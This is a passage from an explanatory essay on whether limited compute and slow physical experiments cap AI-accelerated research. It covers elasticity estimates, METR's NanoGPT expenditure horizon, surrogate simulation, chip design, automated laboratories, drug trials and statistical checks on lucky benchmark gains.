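T is the compute used for training main models, and x adjusts for what can be learned from smaller tests. If a test with a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000. With this model, the estimated elasticity, σ, was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

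The answers differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of an operation falls tenfold and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a full-size test costs ten times as much. Over the period, the four companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the input is computation, they bought far more of it when its price fell, as they would if it could replace labour. If the input is frontier experiments, they spent a growing share on an input whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

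| Data used | σ, baseline model | σ, frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but changing how they calculated prices lowered the elasticity in the baseline model to 0.89. Because that is below one, the inputs become complements instead of substitutes. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of about 300, compared with 32 in the earlier example and no ceiling when the elasticity is above one.

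The frontier-experiments estimate has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level in every company and year, although the model is supposed to measure how companies responded to changes in it. It also puts almost the same numbers on both sides of the fitted equation, so the model's close fit to the data is no evidence that it is right. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

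*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Neither number is a sound basis for a forecast. The more useful result is that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

### Could AI researchers get round the limit?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes an earlier argument by Epoch AI researchers, who cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American factories (a ρ of about −0.4). They argued that an elasticity this low in AI research would end any acceleration from software alone before efficiency had risen tenfold. Tom Davidson, the essay's author, reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about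 2 and 100.

Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, and the median answer was six times.

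He adds that factories adapt to a surplus of labour over years, and that longer-run studies find higher values of ρ, sometimes close to zero. He suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. It could take longer, because they would still need experiments to find out whether the new way of working was better.

The analogy with factories is also weak because AI researchers have more ways to make do with limited resources. They can test an idea on a small model, while a manufacturer would learn little from making tiny washing machines. With abundant labour, they could also design each experiment more carefully, stop weak runs early, and speed up all the software they use. Some kinds of progress, such as better software for turning a model into an agent, may need few large experiments. Davidson argues that only one of these routes has to work, whereas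 under the production function, progress always needs both inputs.

For these reasons he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and he concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He bases this judgement on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. The range also assumes equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a ceiling of at least 30 requires ρ to be above about −0.12.

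Davidson expects compute to have little effect on the early stages of an acceleration, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The production function only partly supports this. With 100 times today's labour, the pace is 6 times today's if ρ = −0.2 and 10 times if ρ = 0. With 1,000 times the labour, the figures are 10 and 32, so a shortage of chips would already have removed about two thirds of the possible speed-up.

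#### The supply of large experiments

Better algorithms can also increase the number of experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. Davidson argues that this undermines the objection, because experiments are no longer a fixed input. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones. A company can't run more near-frontier experiments if it uses its better algorithms to train a more capable model with as much compute as before.

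Davidson answers that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. If frontier experiments and labour were perfect complements, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, progress should have slowed. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite fit the claimed decline in capacity. If the supply of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and training runs grow four- to fivefold, the number of near-frontier experiments falls by between a sixth and a third each year.

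A moderate slowdown in progress could easily go unnoticed, because estimates of the rate of progress vary so widely. Epoch AI collected estimates of how quickly the compute needed in the main stage of training to reach a given ability falls, and they ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho and Whitfill assume steady progress in their calculations but consider the evidence for it weak.

#### Ideas that need a large model

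In the same analysis, from February 2026, Ho argues that compute will probably be a strong constraint. He quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Ho's other concern is that algorithms may need large training runs to be useful at all. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version:

C = min(A, T) × T

If training compute (T) is 100, raising the quality of the algorithms (A) from 50 to 100 doubles the model's ability (C) from 5,000 to 10,000. Any further increase in A doesn't increase C until the company has more chips. Abundant research labour would then produce algorithms that the company couldn't yet use.

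They also offer an explanation more favourable to rapid progress. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute each year and had little reason to look for anything else. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for improvements that work at the scale they have. Ho accepts that such improvements may exist, but suspects they are hard to find, since people haven't found them yet. He thinks improvements in training data might depend less on scale.

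Davidson and Ho disagree less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will provide the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. Ho gives about a 15% chance of software progress of the same size. Both think a large acceleration is likely to run into limits but too probable to ignore.

Experiments that deliberately vary the inputs to research would give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute, using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

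### The NanoGPT speedrun

Nobody has published an experiment of that kind at a leading company, but a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, provides data on what people and agents achieve and how much they spend. Contestants try to train a small language model (124 million parameters in the main version) to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Each record builds on the code of the previous one.

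METR studied the contest's history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Some of their discoveries worked at much larger scale. The third record used Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters. The developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Their adoption of Muon supports Davidson's view that small experiments can lead to improvements in leading models, although METR expects tricks that help only small models not to transfer.

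Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated each record on a four-level scale of how hard its idea would be to think of, and all four of these were in the bottom two levels. One of the agents did find a bug that people had missed for months, though: the compiled program had been ignoring a setting. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, particularly since most recent human records were also modest. The contest's history also doesn't include how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

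#### The expenditure horizon

METR therefore ran its own agents and counted the full cost. In July 2026 it proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people start to achieve more than an agent would for the same money.

Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% reduction in training time, while an agent achieves a 1% reduction for $500 and then finds no further improvements. People would achieve only a 0.2% reduction with $500, but they would catch up with the agent at $2,500. The expenditure horizon is therefore $2,500, even though the agent made all its progress with the first $500.

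The $2,500 figure is METR's estimate of the human cost. Two prolific contributors said they had spent about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8% of the training time. METR combined this with a language model's estimates of the work behind every record to arrive at about 16 hours for each 1% saved, and assumed a wage of $150 an hour. The true cost is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contributors used, and much of the time contributors spent on general thinking and discussion.

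The agents started from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 H100s and tools for running experiments in parallel. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on the language model and GPUs combined. METR tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. Each of these improvements was about as large as the gain from one or two typical human records.

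The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the highest of these is small compared with the roughly $250,000 worth of human work that METR estimates went into the contest by April 2026. METR concludes that agents working alone had so far done little to speed up progress on NanoGPT, though they might have helped people work faster.

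Newer models do better on OpenAI's own NanoGPT test. GPT-5.5 scored 2.65%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which the company released in July 2026, scored 9.69% and 14.5%. Stronger models have come out since. The test doesn't measure the agents' spending against people's, so its scores can't be converted into expenditure horizons.

#### What the agents spent the money on

Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. The agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and kept them busy, often with tests of little value. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of which were different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but he praised GPT-5.5 for rewriting how the program loads its data, a change it made after timing each training step.

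METR blames part of the cost on its own set-up and expects that a better one would make the same improvements cheaper, but it doubts that this would raise the horizons much. The agents usually found their improvements early and then made little progress. The agent in the example got stuck after spending $500. If it had made the same improvements for $100, people would still have caught up with it at $2,500.

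The human contributors used far less compute for each improvement. METR interviewed two of them, who had set 25 records between them and had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records. The experiments in one agent run that used its full budget could cost more than that, for an improvement of 1% or 1.5%. One of the two contributors told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The contributors mostly worked on a single GPU and spent much of their time looking for an idea worth testing.

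That may be less true at a leading company, where large experiments cost far more. A NanoGPT run uses eight GPUs for less than 90 seconds, which costs about 60 cents at $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, an agent can test hundreds of poor ideas. METR notes that researchers may need millions of dollars' worth of training compute to find out how well a new training method works on a leading model. At that cost, an agent with poor research taste would use up its budget after very few attempts.

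## Simulation and physical testing in the sciences

A NanoGPT contestant can test the finished program itself for about 60 cents. Researchers in chemistry, robotics and chip design eventually have to test a physical object, and one test can cost thousands of dollars or take months. They use simulations to decide which tests are worth running.

Suppose a team wants a new battery material. It generates a million candidate crystals on a computer and simulates how well each would conduct electric charge. It then makes the best 20 in the laboratory and measures them. Some turn out worse than predicted, and the team uses the differences to correct the simulator before screening the next batch.

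Agents can generate the candidates, run the simulations and analyse the measurements, but the crystals still take as long to make. If each round takes three weeks of simulation and three weeks of laboratory work, even instant simulation only doubles the speed. A more accurate simulator can save more time by putting good candidates on the first shortlist, so the team needs fewer rounds.

### Surrogate models

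The standard way to simulate a crystal is density functional theory (DFT), which uses an approximation to quantum mechanics to calculate the crystal's energy. This can take hours for a single candidate crystal. A surrogate model is a machine-learning model trained on the inputs and outputs of a slow simulator to predict the output without running the simulation.

If one simulation takes ten hours, simulating a million crystals takes ten million machine-hours. The team could instead simulate 1,000 crystals, using 10,000 machine-hours, and train a surrogate on the results. If the surrogate takes a tenth of a second per crystal, it can screen the whole million in 28 hours. Total computing time falls about a thousandfold, and nearly all of what remains is spent on the training simulations. Those simulations are independent, so 1,000 machines could finish them in ten hours.

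A surrogate is most reliable for candidates that resemble its training examples, which is a problem when the aim is to find something new. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this by repeatedly retraining their surrogate, GNoME. It predicted which crystals would be stable according to DFT, meaning they would not release energy by turning into other known compounds. The researchers checked the promising ones with DFT and added the results to the training data. The share of selected structures that passed this check rose from less than 6% to more than 80%, and the search found 381,000 new structures that were stable according to DFT. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

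The 80% figure measures agreement with DFT, which only approximates a real crystal. Chemists also can't learn from predicted stability how to make a material or whether it is useful. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

### How much fidelity is worth

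Fidelity is how closely the results of a simulation match the real thing. One way to measure it is the correlation r between simulated and real quality, which is 1 for a perfect simulator and 0 for a useless one. If both qualities follow a bell curve, and we measure them in standard deviations from the average, then

z = r × x + √(1 − r²) × e

where x is the simulated score, z is the real quality and e is everything the simulator misses. Because e averages zero whatever the value of x, a candidate with a simulated score of x has an expected real quality of r × x. If a team simulates n candidates and picks the best, its expected real quality is therefore r × E(n), where E(n) is the expected maximum from the best-of-n calculation.

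| Candidates simulated | Expected top simulated score | Real quality at r = 0.5 | At r = 0.7 | At r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Testing a thousand candidates in a good simulator (r = 0.9) gives a better result than testing a million in a poor one (r = 0.5). Matching that result with the poor simulator would take about 200 million candidates. The poor simulator's top candidate would also be, on average, only half as good as the simulation predicted.

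Scannell and Bosley made a similar argument about drug research in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They calculated that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the effect in patients by 0.1 can help as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many compounds. They offer this as one reason drug companies did not become more productive even as their screening machines became far faster. The formula above gives a similar answer. With 1,000 candidates, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as having 12 times as many.

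The comparison changes if the team can make several of the top candidates and keep the one that really is best.

| Candidates tested for real | Million simulated at r = 0.5 | Thousand simulated at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

With ten real tests, the million candidates give the better result. The poor simulator leaves a lot of uncertainty about each candidate on the shortlist, and some turn out much better than predicted. Few of the thousand candidates are much better than 3.2, so more tests hardly help. Fidelity therefore matters most when real tests are so slow or expensive that a team can run only a few.

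The same calculation shows when a surrogate is worth using. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with the simulator, the simulator has a correlation of 0.8 with reality, and their errors are unrelated. The surrogate's correlation with reality is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. In the earlier example, 10,000 machine-hours were enough for 1,000 simulations or for a surrogate that could screen a million crystals. The surrogate is the better choice despite its lower fidelity, because picking the best of a million crystals with it gives an expected quality of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for the best of 1,000 simulated crystals.

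These figures assume that the simulator is equally accurate for every candidate. But the highest scores often come from unusual candidates that the simulator gets wrong, so the correlation can be much lower among the top candidates than on average.

### Training robots in simulation

Robots can learn to walk by trial and error, but a real robot falls over, breaks and can make only one attempt at a time. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated thousands of copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a single GPU. All the copies used the same controller, the program that controls the legs. After each short round of walking, training adjusted the controller to make successful movements more likely. The controller learned to walk on flat ground in less than four minutes and on uneven ground in 20. It also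 worked when the researchers transferred it to the physical robot.

This success came partly from earlier work on making the simulator more accurate. ANYmal's motors contain springs and electronics that simple equations describe poorly. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues recorded more than a million measurements from the real motors in less than four minutes. They used this data to train a small surrogate model to predict the force each motor would produce. Rudin and colleagues used such a model in their simulator. They also varied the friction of the ground, added errors to the sensor readings and pushed the simulated robots at random. A controller that copes with these variations is less likely to depend on a detail that the simulator gets wrong.

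More simulated practice can't always make up for an inaccurate simulation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a controller for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulation. The physical hand then succeeded in 60% of attempts on cubes that needed 15 turns, but in only 20% of attempts on the hardest cubes. Robots have improved a lot since then, but fingers sliding over an object are still harder to simulate than feet on firm ground.

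### Designing chips

Chip designers have unusually accurate simulators. An engineer describes a circuit in code, and software turns the code into a layout of standard components. Before anyone manufactures the chip, other programs can check that the circuit gives the right answers and estimate its power use, performance and area (PPA). The main difficulty is that simulating a whole processor is slow.

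One remedy is to test the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents designed a small processor under human supervision, and measurements from an FPGA helped determine which versions to keep. The FPGA completed one standard test 9.6 times faster than simulation and a set of 18 others 13.7 times faster, including setup time. The physical test was also more realistic than the simulation.

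Larger chips need emulators, machines that reproduce the behaviour of a design before the chip exists. AMD used Synopsys emulators to develop software for the MI455X, an AI chip, well before it had a physical one, according to the vendor (Synopsys, 2026). Engineers could save the state of a test and return to it later, which let them work on several bugs in parallel.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in chips that run AI. Some of the circuits were in Jalapeño, the company's first chip of its own, which it began designing with GPT-4o's help in early 2025. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report, one change made a multiplier about 15% smaller and cut its running time from two clock cycles to one. Together, the models' changes reduced the component area of the chip's vector unit by an estimated 13% and that of its matrix unit by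 about 10%. Tests of the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

OpenAI's models also rewrote the code for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, which engineers had already optimised heavily. The best result was a 14% improvement in power, performance and area (PPA). Improvements to blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU were less than 10%. AMD put some of the GPU changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and saved others for future versions. These decisions are better evidence than the percentages alone, because a mistake in a manufactured chip is very expensive to fix.

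OpenAI estimates that its work with AMD achieved a year's worth of design progress in less than five months, a speed-up of at least 2.4 times. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, treats this as an allegation, and it is hard to check unless a second team works on the same blocks without AI. The 14% gain in the title is for the block that improved most, so the whole GPU will probably improve by less.

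A chip also has to be manufactured. Suppose a project needs 12 months of design, four of manufacture and four of testing. Cutting the design to five months shortens the project from 20 months to 13, a speed-up of about 1.5. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip in half the typical time, but that comparison reflects every difference between OpenAI's project and a typical one, not only its use of AI. Faster design can increase the supply of compute for experiments, but only after the new chips have been manufactured and installed in data centres.

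### A laboratory run by GPT-5

Chemists and biologists can automate physical tests as well as simulations. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory in Boston where robots carry samples between instruments. They wanted to make protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture also contains DNA with the instructions for the protein, and many ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids. These interact in ways that are hard to predict, so there was no good simulator and every candidate mixture needed a physical test.

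Smith, Wong and colleagues describe each round of the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 first designed plates with 384 tiny wells. A typical plate held 78 different mixtures, each in four wells to show how much the results varied by chance. A program checked that the robots had every ingredient and could measure out the amounts. The robots then filled the wells and left most plates at 30°C for 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so an instrument measured the brightness of each well to determine how much protein it contained. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes interpreting them, and designed the next set of plates.

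| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results to work from |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, a paper on the previous record, better DNA and bacterial extract |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change in method |
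| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs by a marking scheme that experts had written |

The rounds add up to about 28,000 mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates, totals that seem to include tests outside the six rounds. The best mixture produced protein at $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

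The project took six months. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. The reaction itself usually took only 20 hours, so six in a row would have taken five days. More robots and better organisation could therefore cut much of the remaining time, but people had a lot to do between rounds. They bought new ingredients, changed solutions that the robots could not measure accurately, and improved the bacterial extract. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' procedures and loaded the materials.

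GPT-5 made few obvious mistakes. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, one because of a unit conversion error. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's ideas, because the largest jump came in round 3, when it gained its new tools and the paper on the previous record, and people had also just improved the DNA and the extract. The researchers also did not compare GPT-5 with human experts or an older search method using the same laboratory.

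The plates were an imperfect substitute for the 2-millilitre tubes in which the researchers measured the final cost. Mixtures in tubes get more oxygen and usually make more protein. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in a small well. Another of the six finalists made the most in a well, 0.78, but came second to last in tubes. Across the six, the correlation between the two measurements was about −0.5. This doesn't show that the plates were useless, because the sample was small and every mixture in it had already been selected for doing well, but it suggests that running more plates would not have been a reliable way to choose between the finalists.

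The improvement may also be specific to one protein. Smith and colleagues tried one of the finalists on 12 other proteins, and a standard laboratory test detected the product for only six of them.

### The disputed materials of the A-Lab

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, tries to make new inorganic materials. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described its first results in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). They chose 58 target compounds that should be stable according to calculations by Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. For each target, the lab used machine-learning models trained on published papers to propose which powders to mix and what temperature to heat them to.

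Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Each crystal structure scatters X-rays in a particular pattern, so a program could estimate how much of the target the sample contained. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another program used the failed reactions to propose a new recipe. In 17 days, the laboratory tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and reported making 41 of the 58 compounds. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of these, and recipes revised after failures produced the other six.

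In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray patterns and concluded that the lab had not discovered any new materials. The DFT calculations had assumed that each element has its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share positions at random. Leeman and colleagues found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. They also judged that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was not yet reliable.

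Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the laboratory as a demonstration of what robots could do without human help. The robots did make hundreds of samples in 17 days. The dispute is about a mistake that began in the simulation and that the laboratory's analysis missed. The loop at the start of this section uses real measurements to correct the simulator, which works only if the measurements are accurate enough to reveal the simulator's errors.

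### An enzyme found in 21 hours

Anthropic's search for a new enzyme went much faster than the laboratory work that followed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the company asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Claude agents had a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. They worked for 21.5 hours in 949 sessions, with one agent carrying out each task and a second reviewing it. They identified about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside them, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

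One report described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. An agent had noticed that the DNA next to the enzyme's gene contained a repeating pattern resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the virus copies the repeats into short RNA molecules. They had not yet shown that the enzyme was active or that it acted on those molecules.

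Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery on 23 September, and the system's function was still unknown in early October. To determine the function, scientists would typically have to make the enzyme, test what it does to RNA and DNA, change its gene in the virus and infect bacteria with the altered virus. Many of these experiments depend on the result of an earlier one, and adding more agents does not make bacteria grow faster.

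The history of CRISPR shows that a long delay can have causes other than slow experiments. Scientists first described its repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. In 2005, researchers found an important clue by comparing sequences in databases: the DNA between the repeats matched DNA from viruses. Agents could make such a comparison in hours. For much of those 20 years, the field lacked data and good guesses, and AI could help with at least the guesses.

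### Why medicines take years to test

AI can also shorten the first stage of drug research. Many modern drugs work by attaching tightly to a protein in the body, and designing a new protein that does this has usually taken months for each target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes an experiment in which Claude chose where on the target the new protein should attach, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates by simulation. Claude could use up to 12,500 GPU-hours in 48 hours, which would cost about $37,500 at $3 per GPU-hour. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Claude also interpreted two sets of raw instrument files from the laboratory in 19 and 23 minutes, and put the purity of a compound at 96.4%, almost exactly the laboratory's figure.

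A protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory is still far from being a medicine. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the industry group BIO and its partners, examines drugs in human trials.

| Stage | Average length in years | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2: first good evidence of whether it works | 3.6 | 29% |
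| Phase 3: larger trials | 3.3 | 58% |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 | 91% |
| Whole process | 10.5 | 7.9% |

Some of the time a clinical trial takes goes on planning, recruiting patients and paperwork, which AI could speed up. Researchers spend the rest waiting to see what happens to the patients. If a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks over five years, they can't observe its full effect in one year.

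Doctors sometimes save time by measuring something, such as blood pressure, that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. As with a simulator, a good result may not hold for the real outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

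Trials can go much faster when the need is urgent and the effect appears quickly. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it about 11 months later, in December. Companies prepared for later stages before earlier ones had finished. The main trial needed only a few months to show a large difference between the vaccine and placebo groups because so many people were catching the virus. Even so, the design took less than 1% of the total time, so designing the vaccine faster would have saved almost no time.

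AI could do more for medicine by predicting which drugs will fail. Doubling the share that pass phase 2 would double the number of approved drugs from the same number of candidates, without making any trial shorter. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano similarly found in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021) that better choices of which drugs to test in people would be worth more than making the early stages faster or cheaper. Those predictions are hard to learn because the most relevant data come from human trials, which are slow and few.

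### Amodei and the marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts many of these limits but still expects a very large acceleration. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he considers the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more of it helps with a given task, and asks what else the task requires. He lists things that could hold back even a very intelligent system, including the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and institutions, and the laws of physics.

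He nevertheless predicts that, once AI systems surpass leading scientists in most fields, biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries that let scientists measure or change living things in new ways, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR. He guesses that scientists make about one such discovery a year. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters a great deal. Many could also have come years earlier, since the necessary facts were already available. If so, a lack of intelligence has delayed discoveries more often than a lack of laboratory time.

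He also expects AI systems to find ways around the other limits, for example by inventing better simulations or more informative experiments. He thinks trials take so long partly because many drugs have small effects that are hard to detect, and that AI could design drugs with larger effects. But he does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments take a minimum amount of time and must be done in sequence.

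Some critics doubt that AI will have the kind of intelligence the argument depends on. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, replied that language models are good at answering questions but poor at asking new ones or challenging accepted ideas. He predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of Amodei's country of geniuses. Models have improved greatly since, and an agent that follows up an odd pattern in raw DNA is doing some of what Wolf thought was missing. But Anthropic's scientists had decided what kind of enzyme to look for, so the example doesn't show that agents can choose the important questions themselves.

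Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the outside world limits how fast people can develop and adopt AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because the necessary knowledge comes from using it in real conditions and more intelligence can't supply it in advance. Scannell and Bosley's work, which predates Amodei's essay, points to a related problem. If the tests available before human trials are poor predictors of the trials' results, AI could produce thousands of drugs that look excellent, and researchers still wouldn't know which ones work.

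Amodei's forecast is easier to believe for treatments that can be developed in parallel than for those that depend on what doctors learned from earlier ones. A thousand drugs for different diseases could go through trials at the same time if there were enough money, doctors and patients. Progress is slower when each treatment builds on the last. A decade is too short for even one such step at 10.5 years per drug, but it is enough for ten if each takes 11 months, as the COVID-19 vaccine did.

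Treatments for ageing are among the hardest to test, because a trial that measures how long people live could take decades. Amodei hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurements such as blood tests that would show within months whether a treatment slows ageing. Researchers would first have to show that the biomarker predicts how long people live. Studies such as UK Biobank have already collected some of the data for this, storing blood from hundreds of thousands of volunteers since 2006 and recording who later fell ill or died. But those records can't show that a new drug which improves the biomarker also lengthens life, and the irregular-heartbeat drugs improved their biomarker without doing so.

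## Checking whether a measured improvement is real

A change to a training recipe can raise a model's score without making the model better. Fast experiments make this problem worse, because an agent that tries more changes has more chances to find one with a misleadingly good score.

### Lucky scores

Two training runs with identical code usually end with slightly different scores because they start from different random numbers. Suppose these differences follow a bell curve, and an agent tests 1,000 ineffective changes once each. The best one will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than the original, by the best-of-n calculation. A researcher who saw only that result would probably believe it, since a single ineffective change scores that high less than once in a thousand tries.

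Autoresearch keeps a change whenever its score beats the best so far. If all the changes are useless, the nth one sets a new record with probability 1/(n + 1), because each of the scores up to that point, including the original program's, is equally likely to be the highest. Over 1,000 changes, the expected number of records is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,001 ≈ 6.5

The log would therefore show six or seven improvements, all due to luck. By the same calculation, luck alone would produce about 6 improvements among the roughly 700 changes that Karpathy's agent tried, and the agent kept about 20. The 11% gain on a larger model is stronger evidence that many of the changes it kept were real improvements.

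Most searches include some useful changes, but luck still exaggerates them. If the true effects average zero and vary with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation σ, a change with a measured gain of x has an expected true gain of

x × s² / (s² + σ²)

When the noise is twice as large as the spread of true effects, only a fifth of the measured gain is real on average.

Running the winner again from new random numbers and ignoring its first score corrects for this luck. Running all 1,000 changes ten times would take 10,000 runs and cut throughput by 90%. Rerunning only the top 20 ten times each adds just 200 runs to the original 1,000. If all 20 are useless, the best will still look about 0.6 standard deviations better than the original, because choosing the highest of 20 averages again favors lucky results. The final winner therefore needs one more set of fresh runs.

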